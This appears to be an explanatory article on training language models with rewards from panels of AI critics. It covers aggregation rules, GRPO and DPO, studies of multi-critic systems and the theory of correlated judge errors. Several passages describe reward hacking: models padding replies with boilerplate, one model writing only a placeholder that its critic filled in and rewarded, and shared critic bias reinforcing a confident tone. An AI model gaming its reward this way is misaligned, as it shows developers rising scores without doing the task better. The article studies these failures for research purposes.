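# Panels of AI critics as a training reward for language models, and the errors they share

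## How AI critics' rankings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write text, scoring that text with a number called a reward, and adjusting the model's weights to make highly rewarded text more likely. For an arithmetic problem or a computer program, the reward can come from an answer key or a set of tests. Essays, summaries and advice can't be graded this way, and paying people to grade every draft in a training run costs too much, so developers often use other AI models as graders.

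A critic is an AI model that scores, compares or ranks another model's outputs; many papers call it an "AI judge" or "LLM judge". A panel, also known as a jury or an ensemble, is a group of critics whose verdicts are combined into one score or ranking. The trained model, or "policy" in technical papers, is the language model whose behaviour the reward changes. Developers use panels in the hope that the critics' mistakes will cancel out, which happens only to the extent that the critics make different mistakes. Shared mistakes matter more in training than in ordinary grading, because training pushes the model towards whatever the panel overrates.

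Some tasks leave more room for such mistakes than others. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that in mathematics or coding the criterion is clear and the critic only has to apply it rigorously. For a chat reply, the verdict can depend on which criteria the critic picks and how it weighs them, so a critic can reason carefully and still reach a bad verdict.

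### Origins

The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained against it. The reward function was already an average of several predictors, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model pick the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. This was the start of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), compared the two kinds of feedback. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's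 summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's summaries 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones.

Juries of AI models were first used for evaluation. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected to the habit of grading with one large model such as GPT-4, because it was expensive and tended to favour outputs from its own model family. Their panel of three smaller models from three companies cost seven to eight times less to run. On the question-answering set Natural Questions, it also agreed better with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.763 against 0.627 for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 was a rather weak judge on this task. One panel member,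 Anthropic's Haiku, reached 0.749 alone, and it slightly beat the panel on another set, HotpotQA.

### What a critic returns

The simplest method is a scoring prompt, in which the critic rates one response at a time, say from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues computed the expected score $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$ from the probability the critic assigned to each possible score, rather than using its stated rating, and rescaled the result to run from -1 to 1. Scoring needs only one call per response, but the scale is hard to keep consistent, and scores bunch together. The bunching can get worse during training. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for later responses fell in a narrower band, which made the responses harder to tell apart.

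In a pairwise comparison, the critic gets two responses and picks the better one. The order of the responses affects its choice, so Lee and colleagues ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Four responses make 6 pairs, eight make 28 and sixteen make 120, and running each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

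In a full ranking, the critic sees all the responses at once and puts them in order. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) argues for this approach because a critic that scores each response alone can't compare it with the others, so sorting the scores can give the wrong order. *RRC* (2026) adds that critics that write their verdicts as text are better suited to ranking than to scoring.

A reward model is a different kind of object. Instead of prompting a general-purpose model, developers train one on a set of preferences until it gives any response a single number. The usual link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

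$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards differ by one point, the labeller should choose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by two points, about 88% of the time. The labels may come from people or from critics. If they come from critics, the reward model learns the critics' habits. Reward models also become less reliable during training, because they learn from responses that the trained model wrote early on, and its writing then changes. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a critic for scores directly during training.

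### From a prompt to a weight update

Many of the systems that turn verdicts into learning use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of a group of responses as the expectation. (Textbooks often call the discarded network a "critic" too. It has nothing to do with AI judges.) With a panel, one training step goes like this:

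1. The trained model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; some later systems use 8.
2. Each critic gives its verdict on the responses.
3. A fixed rule combines the verdicts into one reward $r_i$ for each response.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each response its advantage.
5. The algorithm changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

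The advantage formula is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so a weak paragraph in a winning essay is reinforced along with the rest. To keep each update small, GRPO clips the effect of large changes in a response's probability and usually penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then writes new responses and the cycle repeats, with no human labels at any stage.

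### Three critics, four responses

Suppose three critics score responses A to D out of 10.

| Response | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Mean minus group average | Rank points | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.00 | +1.42 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.00 | +0.42 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 | -1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.00 | -0.58 | 3 | 3 |

The mean is the most common rule. The four means average 5.58, and subtracting that from each mean gives the unscaled advantages in the table. Training reinforces A strongly and B a little, and it discourages C and D. Response D has a negative advantage, even though it received the joint-highest score in the table, because two critics gave it low scores.

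Rank points, also called the Borda count, use only the order in which each critic ranks the responses. The response a critic puts last gets 0 points, the next 1, then 2, then 3. The totals give the same order as the means (A, B, D, C), but the gaps change. B is now close behind A and well ahead of D, and critic 1's high score for D counts only as one first place. Win rates are nearly equivalent to rank points. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that compares every pair in the group and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. For one critic with consistent preferences, that share equals the response's rank points divided by the number of opponents.

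Taking the minimum sets a response's reward to the lowest score any critic gives it. This ranks D last, below C, because critic 2 gave D a 3. The rule prevents a response from earning a high reward by impressing only one critic, but a single mistaken low score can also give a good response a low reward.

Majority vote works best on yes-or-no verdicts. If a score of 5 or more counts as a pass, A and B pass unanimously, C and D fail by two votes to one, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the critics are instead asked which response is best, there is no majority, because each has a different favourite. Verga and colleagues used majority voting for correct-or-incorrect verdicts but averaged scores on a five-point scale, where three critics often failed to produce a clear majority.

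What is averaged also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked their critics questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and took a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of "Yes". With logarithms, a confident "no" lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. If three equally weighted critics give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.60, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.20.

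### Only differences within the group matter

If all three critics score every response two points higher, the means rise to 9, 8, 6.33 and 7 and the group average rises to 7.58, but the advantages do not change. A critic that is uniformly harsh or lenient therefore does no harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to these methods, explains that GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

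It follows that a group with no differences teaches nothing. As *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) notes, a prompt contributes no GRPO update when all its sampled rewards are identical. This is the main practical argument for rankings. *RankBuffer* (2026) turns a complete order into evenly spaced rewards,

$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2q_i}{G-1},$$

where $q_i$ is 0 for the worst response and $G-1$ for the best. The order A, B, D, C becomes 1, 0.33, -0.33 and -1. Across four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, the method beat the strongest baseline that scored responses one by one by 3.83 points on average. The same critic model supplied the training reward and graded the benchmarks, so part of that gain may reflect a better fit to this critic's tastes. *G3PO* (2026) cites a similar result for another rank-based method, GOPO, which did better than GRPO on tasks that depend more on subjective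 judgement.

Rankings also have a drawback, because four equally good responses still receive rewards from -1 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation can similarly exaggerate small differences in scores. If three critics score four responses and all twelve scores are 7 except for one 8 and one 6 on different responses, those two responses have advantages of +0.33 and -0.33 before scaling. After scaling with the sample standard deviation, they have +1.22 and -1.22. Response A in the worked example gets about the same advantage after the same scaling, +1.21, so a one-point difference from one critic now affects training as much as a clear win. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions where the rewards barely vary, and Rentschler and Roberts follow that advice.

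### Preference pairs and best-of-K selection

The same rankings can train a model without GRPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs only pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, with no separate reward model. The worked example could supply one pair, A over C, or all six. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model, and it changes the model most on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Here too, only differences between rewards matter. Rafailov and colleagues show that the implied preferences and the best model stay the same if the rewards for all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount.

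In best-of-K selection, a simpler method, the model writes K responses, the panel picks the top one, and developers either deliver it to the user or add it to the data for further training. The panel needs to identify the best response accurately, and averaging repeated scores helps. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave GPT-5.4 sets of four responses with one correct choice in each. It picked the correct response 71.7% of the time with a single score per response and 81.5% of the time with the mean of eight scores. Much of the error had come from ties, which fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Averaging eight scores from one model reduces its random variation but leaves its fixed preferences in place, and those preferences are the reason to add other critics.

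### When the reward rises and the work does not improve

Reward hacking occurs when the trained model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If a phrase or habit earns undeserved points, responses that contain it get higher advantages, and training makes them more common. In an early case, Bai and colleagues found that after too much training, their models added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

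Averaging the critics' scores reduces an error that only one critic makes, but not an error they all share. In the worked example, suppose one critic overrates response C by two points because of its confident tone. C's advantage rises from -1.25 to -0.75, and training still discourages it. If all three critics make the same mistake, C's advantage rises to +0.25, and training reinforces the confident tone. B's advantage falls to -0.08, even though B is a better response and its scores have not changed.

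## Training systems that use several critics

A panel of three critics takes about three times as much compute to run as one critic of the same size, so developers need to know whether it trains a better model. Published systems give little direct evidence on this, partly because "multi-agent" can mean several models scoring the same response, copies of one model doing different jobs, or no panel at all. In *SAGE*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained four "agents" together, but only one is a critic. It runs on the same weights as the model it grades, and an answer key or a set of tests determines whether the solutions are correct.

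### Models that score one another

Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, built the simplest kind of panel, called a Panel of Peers. Its members were three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They shared a training recipe but were built on different language models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Vicuna-7B). For each question, every member wrote 15 answers. The members then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity, without seeing a correct answer. The researchers added each member's five ratings, divided the sum by 25 and averaged the results across the panel. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair if the higher average was at least 0.85. All three models then trained on roughly 300,000 examples with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that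 needs no reference model. The researchers ran this cycle three times.

The models started with average scores between 47.7% and 48.7% on 15 benchmarks and finished between 56.4% and 58.2%. Most of the benchmark questions have known answers, so the gain can't just reflect the panel's preferences. Scores rose by 17 to 29 points on ScienceQA, whose training set was in the data mixture, but by at most 2.2 points on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that aren't in the image. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the Vicuna-based model on the correct answers for the same 900,000 examples, it averaged 54.0%, about three points less than with the panel.

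It is less clear how much of this came from having three critics. In a test that selected answers without training, the panel did worse when a single model wrote all the answers, so some of the benefit seems to come from having three writers, which also gave the panel 45 answers to choose from instead of 15. Leaving out the scores that models gave their own answers made little difference. Results improved when two larger models, with 34 and 40 billion parameters, did the grading, which suggests that the critics' ability can matter more than their number.

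The rule for combining scores mattered less. Adjusting the weights for disagreement between members worked slightly better than the plain mean, and taking the minimum worked slightly worse. Showing a critic all the answers at once did worse than having it score them separately, contrary to what one would expect from the ranking methods described earlier. With 45 answers, the prompts became too long for the models to follow.

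The answer-selection test compared the panel with the average of its members, not with the best one. After one round, the Vicuna-based model scored 68.7% on the MMBench benchmark, against 64.5% for a training method in which the model acts as its own critic. But the panel's training set had 300,000 examples and the other method's had 17,000, which weakens the comparison.

### Dividing the work

Many training systems for open-ended tasks score a response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In the usual arrangement, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes it, one critic gives a true-or-false verdict $z_k$ on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

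$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A fault can have a negative weight $w_k$. Suppose accuracy counts for 3, relevance for 2 and padding for -1. A response that is accurate, relevant and padded scores (3 + 2 - 1)/5, or 0.8.

Developers can also divide the criteria among several critics. In Meta's "mixture of judges", an early version from 2024, rule-based and model-based judges checked whether responses broke a task's constraints, while reward models rated quality. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes specialist evaluators for qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety. An aggregator combines their scores into one reward, along with measures of agreement between evaluators and repetition in the text. Dividing the criteria makes it easier to see why a response scored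 badly, but it does much less to correct critics' mistakes. If only one critic checks the facts, the others cannot outvote it when it is wrong.

In other systems, critics with different jobs work on a single decision. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained Qwen2.5 14B to propose research ideas. The critics receive a research question, the proposed idea and the abstract of a published paper that addressed the question. Two "analysts" discuss whether the idea matches the paper's core method, and an "evaluator" reads the discussion and sets the reward at 1 or 0. All three are copies of GPT-OSS 120B, so they probably share many blind spots, but they can check the idea against the abstract, which comes from outside the panel.

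The researchers adopted this design after their earlier critics kept rewarding bad ideas. In the oddest case, the trained model wrote only a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", where its idea should have been. The critic, which had the paper's abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract and gave a reward of 1.

To compare designs, the team used 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. With a single call to one critic, 85% of the rewarded ideas deserved the reward. With one analyst the figure was 90.6%, and with the full system it was 100%. The perfect score is probably optimistic, because the team tried more than fifty prompts and measured its changes on the same 177 ideas. The score also doesn't count good ideas that the critics rejected. In evaluations by AI critics and human experts, the trained model beat the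 researchers' baselines on novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. However, the gain in precision was measured on fixed examples, so it doesn't show how much the model improved from having three critics instead of one.

### Panels that label data for a reward model

A panel can also label the examples on which developers train a reward model, before reinforcement learning starts. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a single critic when training Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions.

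Five agents produced the labels. One retrieved examples of good greetings, one argued for the greeting under review and one argued against it. A judge weighed the arguments, and the last agent checked the judge's reasoning. The resulting 7,896 preference pairs trained a reward model. The single critic scored each new greeting directly, as a 0 or a 1. The researchers improved its prompt by having another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise, and by analysing the critic's mistakes. Both rewards then went into GRPO, and human evaluators judged the results:

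| Training | Rated good, common occasions | Rated good, ordinary occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Single critic, no fine-tuning first | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Single critic after fine-tuning | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Multi-agent reward model after fine-tuning | 94.6% | 91.2% |

Wei and colleagues found that the multi-agent reward model scored higher than the single critic when both started from the same fine-tuned model. The highest scores overall came from a single-critic run that skipped fine-tuning, and they concluded that the single critic was the better method. It does have a practical advantage, because the multi-agent reward model's run without fine-tuning did not converge.

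None of these gaps is large. The published percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with each figure coming from 500 greetings. If so, a gap of 0.4 points is a difference of two greetings. The comparison also changes several things at once, since one reward is a graded score from a trained model and the other is a yes-or-no verdict from a prompted model.

The researchers removed the labelling agents one at a time and found that they did not work as a panel of independent graders. The full system correctly classified 87.6% of 2,000 greetings, which were labelled "good" or "bad" according to how often people clicked on and copied them. The single critic classified 85.5% correctly. Without the agent that argued in favour, the system recognised only 7.4% of the good greetings. Without the agent that argued against, it accepted nearly everything and was right half the time. These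 two agents are deliberately biased in opposite directions, and the design works only when their biases balance.

A reward model can outperform the panel that helped label its training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes using a group of AI judges to help label preference data under human guidance. The judges' combined verdicts averaged 86.0 across a set of reward-model benchmarks, while the best reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6. The judges scored higher on two benchmarks that mostly test objective correctness. Because humans guided the labeling, this result doesn't show that training on a panel's verdicts alone is enough to surpass the panel.

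### When combining critics made things worse

The most direct comparison between panels and their members went badly for the panels. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, were training a model that is itself a critic. It sees a question about an image and two answers, writes a rubric, applies it and picks the better answer. Its reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

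The accuracy reward is +1 if the model picks the answer that the preference label favours and -1 otherwise, and the format reward is 1 for a correctly laid-out response. For the proxy reward, a second critic with frozen weights gets the same question and answers along with the new rubric, and the reward is +1 if it picks the right answer and -1 otherwise. The idea is that a good rubric should also work for a critic that didn't write it.

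With no proxy, the trained model scored 72.17% on the VL-RewardBench benchmark. Each of the four best proxies improved on that when used alone, with scores from 73.70% to 75.22%. The researchers then tried every pair and trio of the four, averaging their rewards. Every combination did substantially worse than the best single proxy. The best combination reached only 62.71%, which is lower than even the 69.53% the model scored before reinforcement learning.

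Qiu and colleagues blame conflicting signals. One proxy would reward a rubric that another penalised, and they think this made the average close to random noise. Such conflicts may have contributed, but they don't fully explain the size of the drop. When two proxies disagree, +1 and -1 average to zero and the accuracy reward still applies, so one might expect the result to fall back towards 72%. An unstable training run or a fault in the set-up could also cause a collapse like this, and the published scores have no error bars to help rule these out.

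Three of the four proxies were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so models from one family can apparently disagree enough to cause problems. In the same study, a single weak critic also did harm. Training with a 3-billion-parameter proxy reduced accuracy on another benchmark to 76.5%, below the result of training without any proxy. These results make a fairly strong case for testing a panel before relying on it, even though the cause of the four-proxy failure is uncertain.

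### Tournaments with one critic

Developers can also get many verdicts from one critic by having it compare responses repeatedly. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments between responses because individual scores were unreliable. In one example from training, a critic's scores for the same response varied between runs about as much as its scores for different responses did. Much of the apparent difference between responses was therefore noise, which GRPO then magnified.

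Their critic sees two attempts at a task such as planning a trip, including the reasoning and the use of tools along the way. It scores each pair in both orders, and the attempt with the higher total wins. The final places become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the winner to 0 for last place. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with five tournament formats, using groups of eight attempts, and measured how often the results beat reference answers from strong commercial models:

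| Format | Matches for eight attempts | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The model's win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4%. Seeded single elimination used half as many matches as a full round robin and did almost as well. It first compares every attempt with a reference attempt and uses the results to arrange the bracket, so that two strong attempts are less likely to meet in the first round.

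In the main experiment, the tournament-trained model won 41.8% of its travel-planning comparisons, against 16.4% for ordinary GRPO with individual scores. Part of that difference arose because the tournament critic was given the steps the model took to reach its answers, while the critic in the GRPO runs was given only the final answers. Two commercial AI models from different families graded the comparisons, so the results don't depend on one grader's preferences. However, the training reward does depend on a single critic's preferences, and a critic that favours long itineraries will favour them in all 28 matches.

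### Checking one critic against another

If only one critic supplies the reward, researchers can at least check whether a critic from another company would have ranked the outputs similarly. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. The "critics" in their title are models that write advice on a draft. The reward comes from a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, which reads the draft, the advice and the revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the advice found a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that part of the draft improved.

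The adviser trains with GRPO on these scores, with four pieces of advice for each draft. The writer, Qwen3-8B, then trains with DPO to prefer revisions that improved on its first drafts. Three rounds of this raised the writer's score on WritingBench, which an AI model grades, from 72.33 to 76.72. The researchers also ran a small blind test with people on 50 prompts, first comparing the original model with a writer whose adviser was trained in a single stage. The majority preferred the trained writer on 42 prompts and the original on 3, with 5 ties. People also preferred the three-round writer to the single-stage one, by 36 to 5.

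For the agreement check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 outputs, four for each of 200 prompts, using the same instructions as GPT-OSS-120B. The two critics shared a top choice for 89.5% of the prompts and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs.

The higher figure is hard to interpret because several outputs could tie for first place, and the researchers counted a match whenever the two critics shared at least one top output. Random choices would match 25% of the time if each critic had one favourite out of four, but 83% of the time if each had two joint favourites. The pair figure is easier to interpret because it leaves out any pair that either critic scored as a tie, so chance agreement is 50%. The critics disagreed on more than a fifth of the remaining pairs.

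Agreement at this level is good evidence that the rewards aren't just noise or a peculiarity of GPT-OSS-120B, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Two critics will agree on about 77% of pairs if each picks the better output 87% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. The same is true if each picks the longer output 87% of the time, whatever its quality.

The timing of the check also matters. Kim and colleagues took their 800 outputs from the original Qwen3-8B, before training could exploit the critic's errors. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, reports a check on 2,000 outputs from the final trained model. The critic that had supplied the reward, a large Qwen model, and an independent critic, DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. This is a more demanding test, because if training had exploited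 a weakness that only the Qwen critic had, the two rankings should have differed more. The correlation would still be high, however, if both critics had the same weakness.

### What the reports leave untested

These studies relied on AI critics for much of their evaluation. Zhang and colleagues took their main travel and research results from two AI critics, and Kim and colleagues used human judges for only 50 prompts. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect preferences shared by the grading models and the critic used in the reward. The Panel of Peers study's benchmarks with known answers and the human ratings of Chinese greetings are better evidence, but neither study trained a model with only the panel's best member for comparison.

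Qiu and colleagues did make that comparison, and their panels did worse, but they tested only one unusual task, in which preference labels supply much of the reward. A more useful experiment would start from one model, train it separately with each critic and with the panel, and have people grade the results. It would also compare three critics with the best one called three times, since repeated scoring helps by itself. None of these systems was tested this way, so their gains can't be credited to having different critics.

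## What theory says about averaging critics that share errors

Adding critics to a panel reduces the errors that differ between critics, but not the errors they all share. A few results from probability theory quantify this, and one of them shows that the size of the remaining error can't be determined from the critics' scores.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In it, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the others. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority's accuracy rises toward 100%.

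Suppose nine critics each pick the better of two responses 68% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that at least five of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.68^k\,0.32^{9-k} \approx 0.87$$

If critics are each right 68% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of three would be right 76% of the time, and one of 25 would be right 97% of the time. The 68% figure is realistic, since it is roughly the average accuracy of the nine critics that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared with Condorcet's ideal, although their task had three options.

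The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each critic is wrong more often than right. If nine independent critics are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, point out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because their votes share causes such as misleading evidence. AI critics read the same response and were often trained on overlapping data, so hiding their verdicts from one another doesn't make them independent.

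Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a more realistic version of the theorem, in which some cases are misleading and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on them. Suppose each critic is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 20% of the time on the misleading fifth. One critic is still right 68% of the time overall. A majority of nine is right 79% of the time, instead of the 87% it would reach if the critics' errors were independent, and adding more critics cannot raise this above 80%, the share of items that aren't misleading. On the misleading items, a majority of nine is wrong 98% of the time, compared with 80% for a single critic.

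It also matters whether the critics are equally accurate. If one critic is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time even when their errors are independent, so the developer would do better to use the best critic alone.

### The effective number of critics

Many panels average scores instead of counting votes. Let $e_j$ be critic $j$'s error on a response, meaning its score minus the response's true quality. Assume that each critic's errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two critics' errors is $\rho$. The panel's error $\bar e$ is the mean of the $J$ individual errors. Its variance combines $J$ variances with $J(J-1)$ covariances:

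$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the variance is $\sigma^2/J$, so nine critics reduce it to a ninth. If $\rho$ is 1, the critics all make the same errors, and averaging does not reduce the variance. For values in between, the $1/J$ term shrinks as the panel grows, but the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

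The effective number of critics is the number of independent critics whose average would have the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Nine critics with $\rho = 0.4$ have an effective number of 9/4.2, or 2.1. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation even thousands of critics are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones. We use 0.4 because Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 in one panel.

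Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the set's combined precision tend to be "remarkably low".

Correlation can also be negative, in which case averaging $J$ critics reduces error more than averaging $J$ independent critics would. If every pair of critics has a correlation of $-1/(J-1)$, the errors cancel completely. The system for labelling Chinese greetings relied on a similar kind of cancellation between its two opposed agents. Critics that are all meant to do the same job well are unlikely to have errors that cancel to this extent.

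### How often the panel ranks two responses wrongly

Training depends on how responses to the same prompt compare, so the variance matters mainly through its effect on rankings. Take two responses whose true quality differs by one standard deviation of a critic's error. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the errors on one response are independent of those on the other. The panel ranks the pair wrongly when the difference between its two errors outweighs the difference in quality. With $\sigma = 1$ and $v = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$, that difference has variance $2v$, so

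$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Panel | Variance $v$ | Effective number | Wrong rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.00 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Three independent critics | 0.33 | 3.0 | 11% |
| Nine independent critics | 0.11 | 9.0 | 1.7% |
| Three critics, $\rho = 0.4$ | 0.60 | 1.7 | 18% |
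| Nine critics, $\rho = 0.4$ | 0.47 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Infinitely many critics, $\rho = 0.4$ | 0.40 | 2.5 | 13% |

Panels still help at a correlation of 0.4. Three critics reduce the share of wrong rankings from 24% to 18%, which may be enough to justify using them. Going from three critics to nine reduces it by only three more points, and even an infinite panel would make more errors than three independent critics. Halving the correlation helps more. Nine critics with $\rho = 0.2$ would rank 9% of such pairs wrongly.

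The example is somewhat pessimistic for comparisons between similar responses. If a critic overrates both responses by the same amount, the error cancels out.

### Votes and unanimous panels

Counting votes doesn't get around the limit. The standard model for correlated votes gives each critic a hidden score on every item,

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where $W$ is common to all the critics, $\xi_j$ is specific to critic $j$, and both are standard normal variables. A critic is wrong when its hidden score falls below a threshold, which the model sets to match the critic's error rate $\varepsilon$. In a very large panel the individual parts average out, and what remains is $W$. When $W$ is low enough, most of the critics are wrong together.

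Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the error rate that remains with infinitely many equally accurate, equally correlated models:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

An error rate of 24% and a correlation of 0.4 give a panel error rate of 13%, the same as in the ranking example. By this formula, critics that are each right 68% of the time can reach only 77% together, far below the 100% in Condorcet's theorem. Turkmen and colleagues proved that no way of combining the votes can beat this limit. Better weights can help when some critics are more accurate or less correlated than others, but the model treats all critics as equally accurate and equally correlated.

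The two formulas use different correlations, which are easy to confuse. The variance formula uses the correlation between the critics' errors. For yes-or-no verdicts, that means marking each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlating the marks. The voting model uses the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher. For critics that are right 68% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.4 produces a correlation of only about 0.25 between the marks. Anyone who puts the lower number into the voting model will overestimate the panel's accuracy.

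Correlated errors also weaken voting rules stricter than a majority. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that correlation always makes a rule requiring every critic to approve less protective. If five critics each wrongly approve a bad response 25% of the time and their errors are independent, all five approve it only 0.1% of the time. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, all five approve it 3.8% of the time. A reward based on the minimum score has the same weakness.

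Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be evidence that a response is bad when critics' errors are more correlated on bad responses than on good ones. For example, suppose nine critics each independently approve a good response 80% of the time. One bad response in five contains a trick that makes all nine approve it, and each critic independently approves the other bad responses 20% of the time. A good response then gets nine approvals 13% of the time, and a bad one 20% of the time. Exactly eight approvals would be excellent evidence that a response is good, because bad responses almost never get that number.

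Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that with three or more models, the error rates and all the pairwise correlations, and therefore the average correlation, don't determine how often every model fails at once. For example, suppose three critics judge 100 items. Each is wrong on 20 of them, and each pair is wrong together on 4, as many as expected if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. In one panel, the 4 items are the same for every pair, so all three critics fail on them and the majority is wrong on 4 items. In another panel, each pair has its own 4 items, so the critics never all fail together but the majority is wrong on 12.

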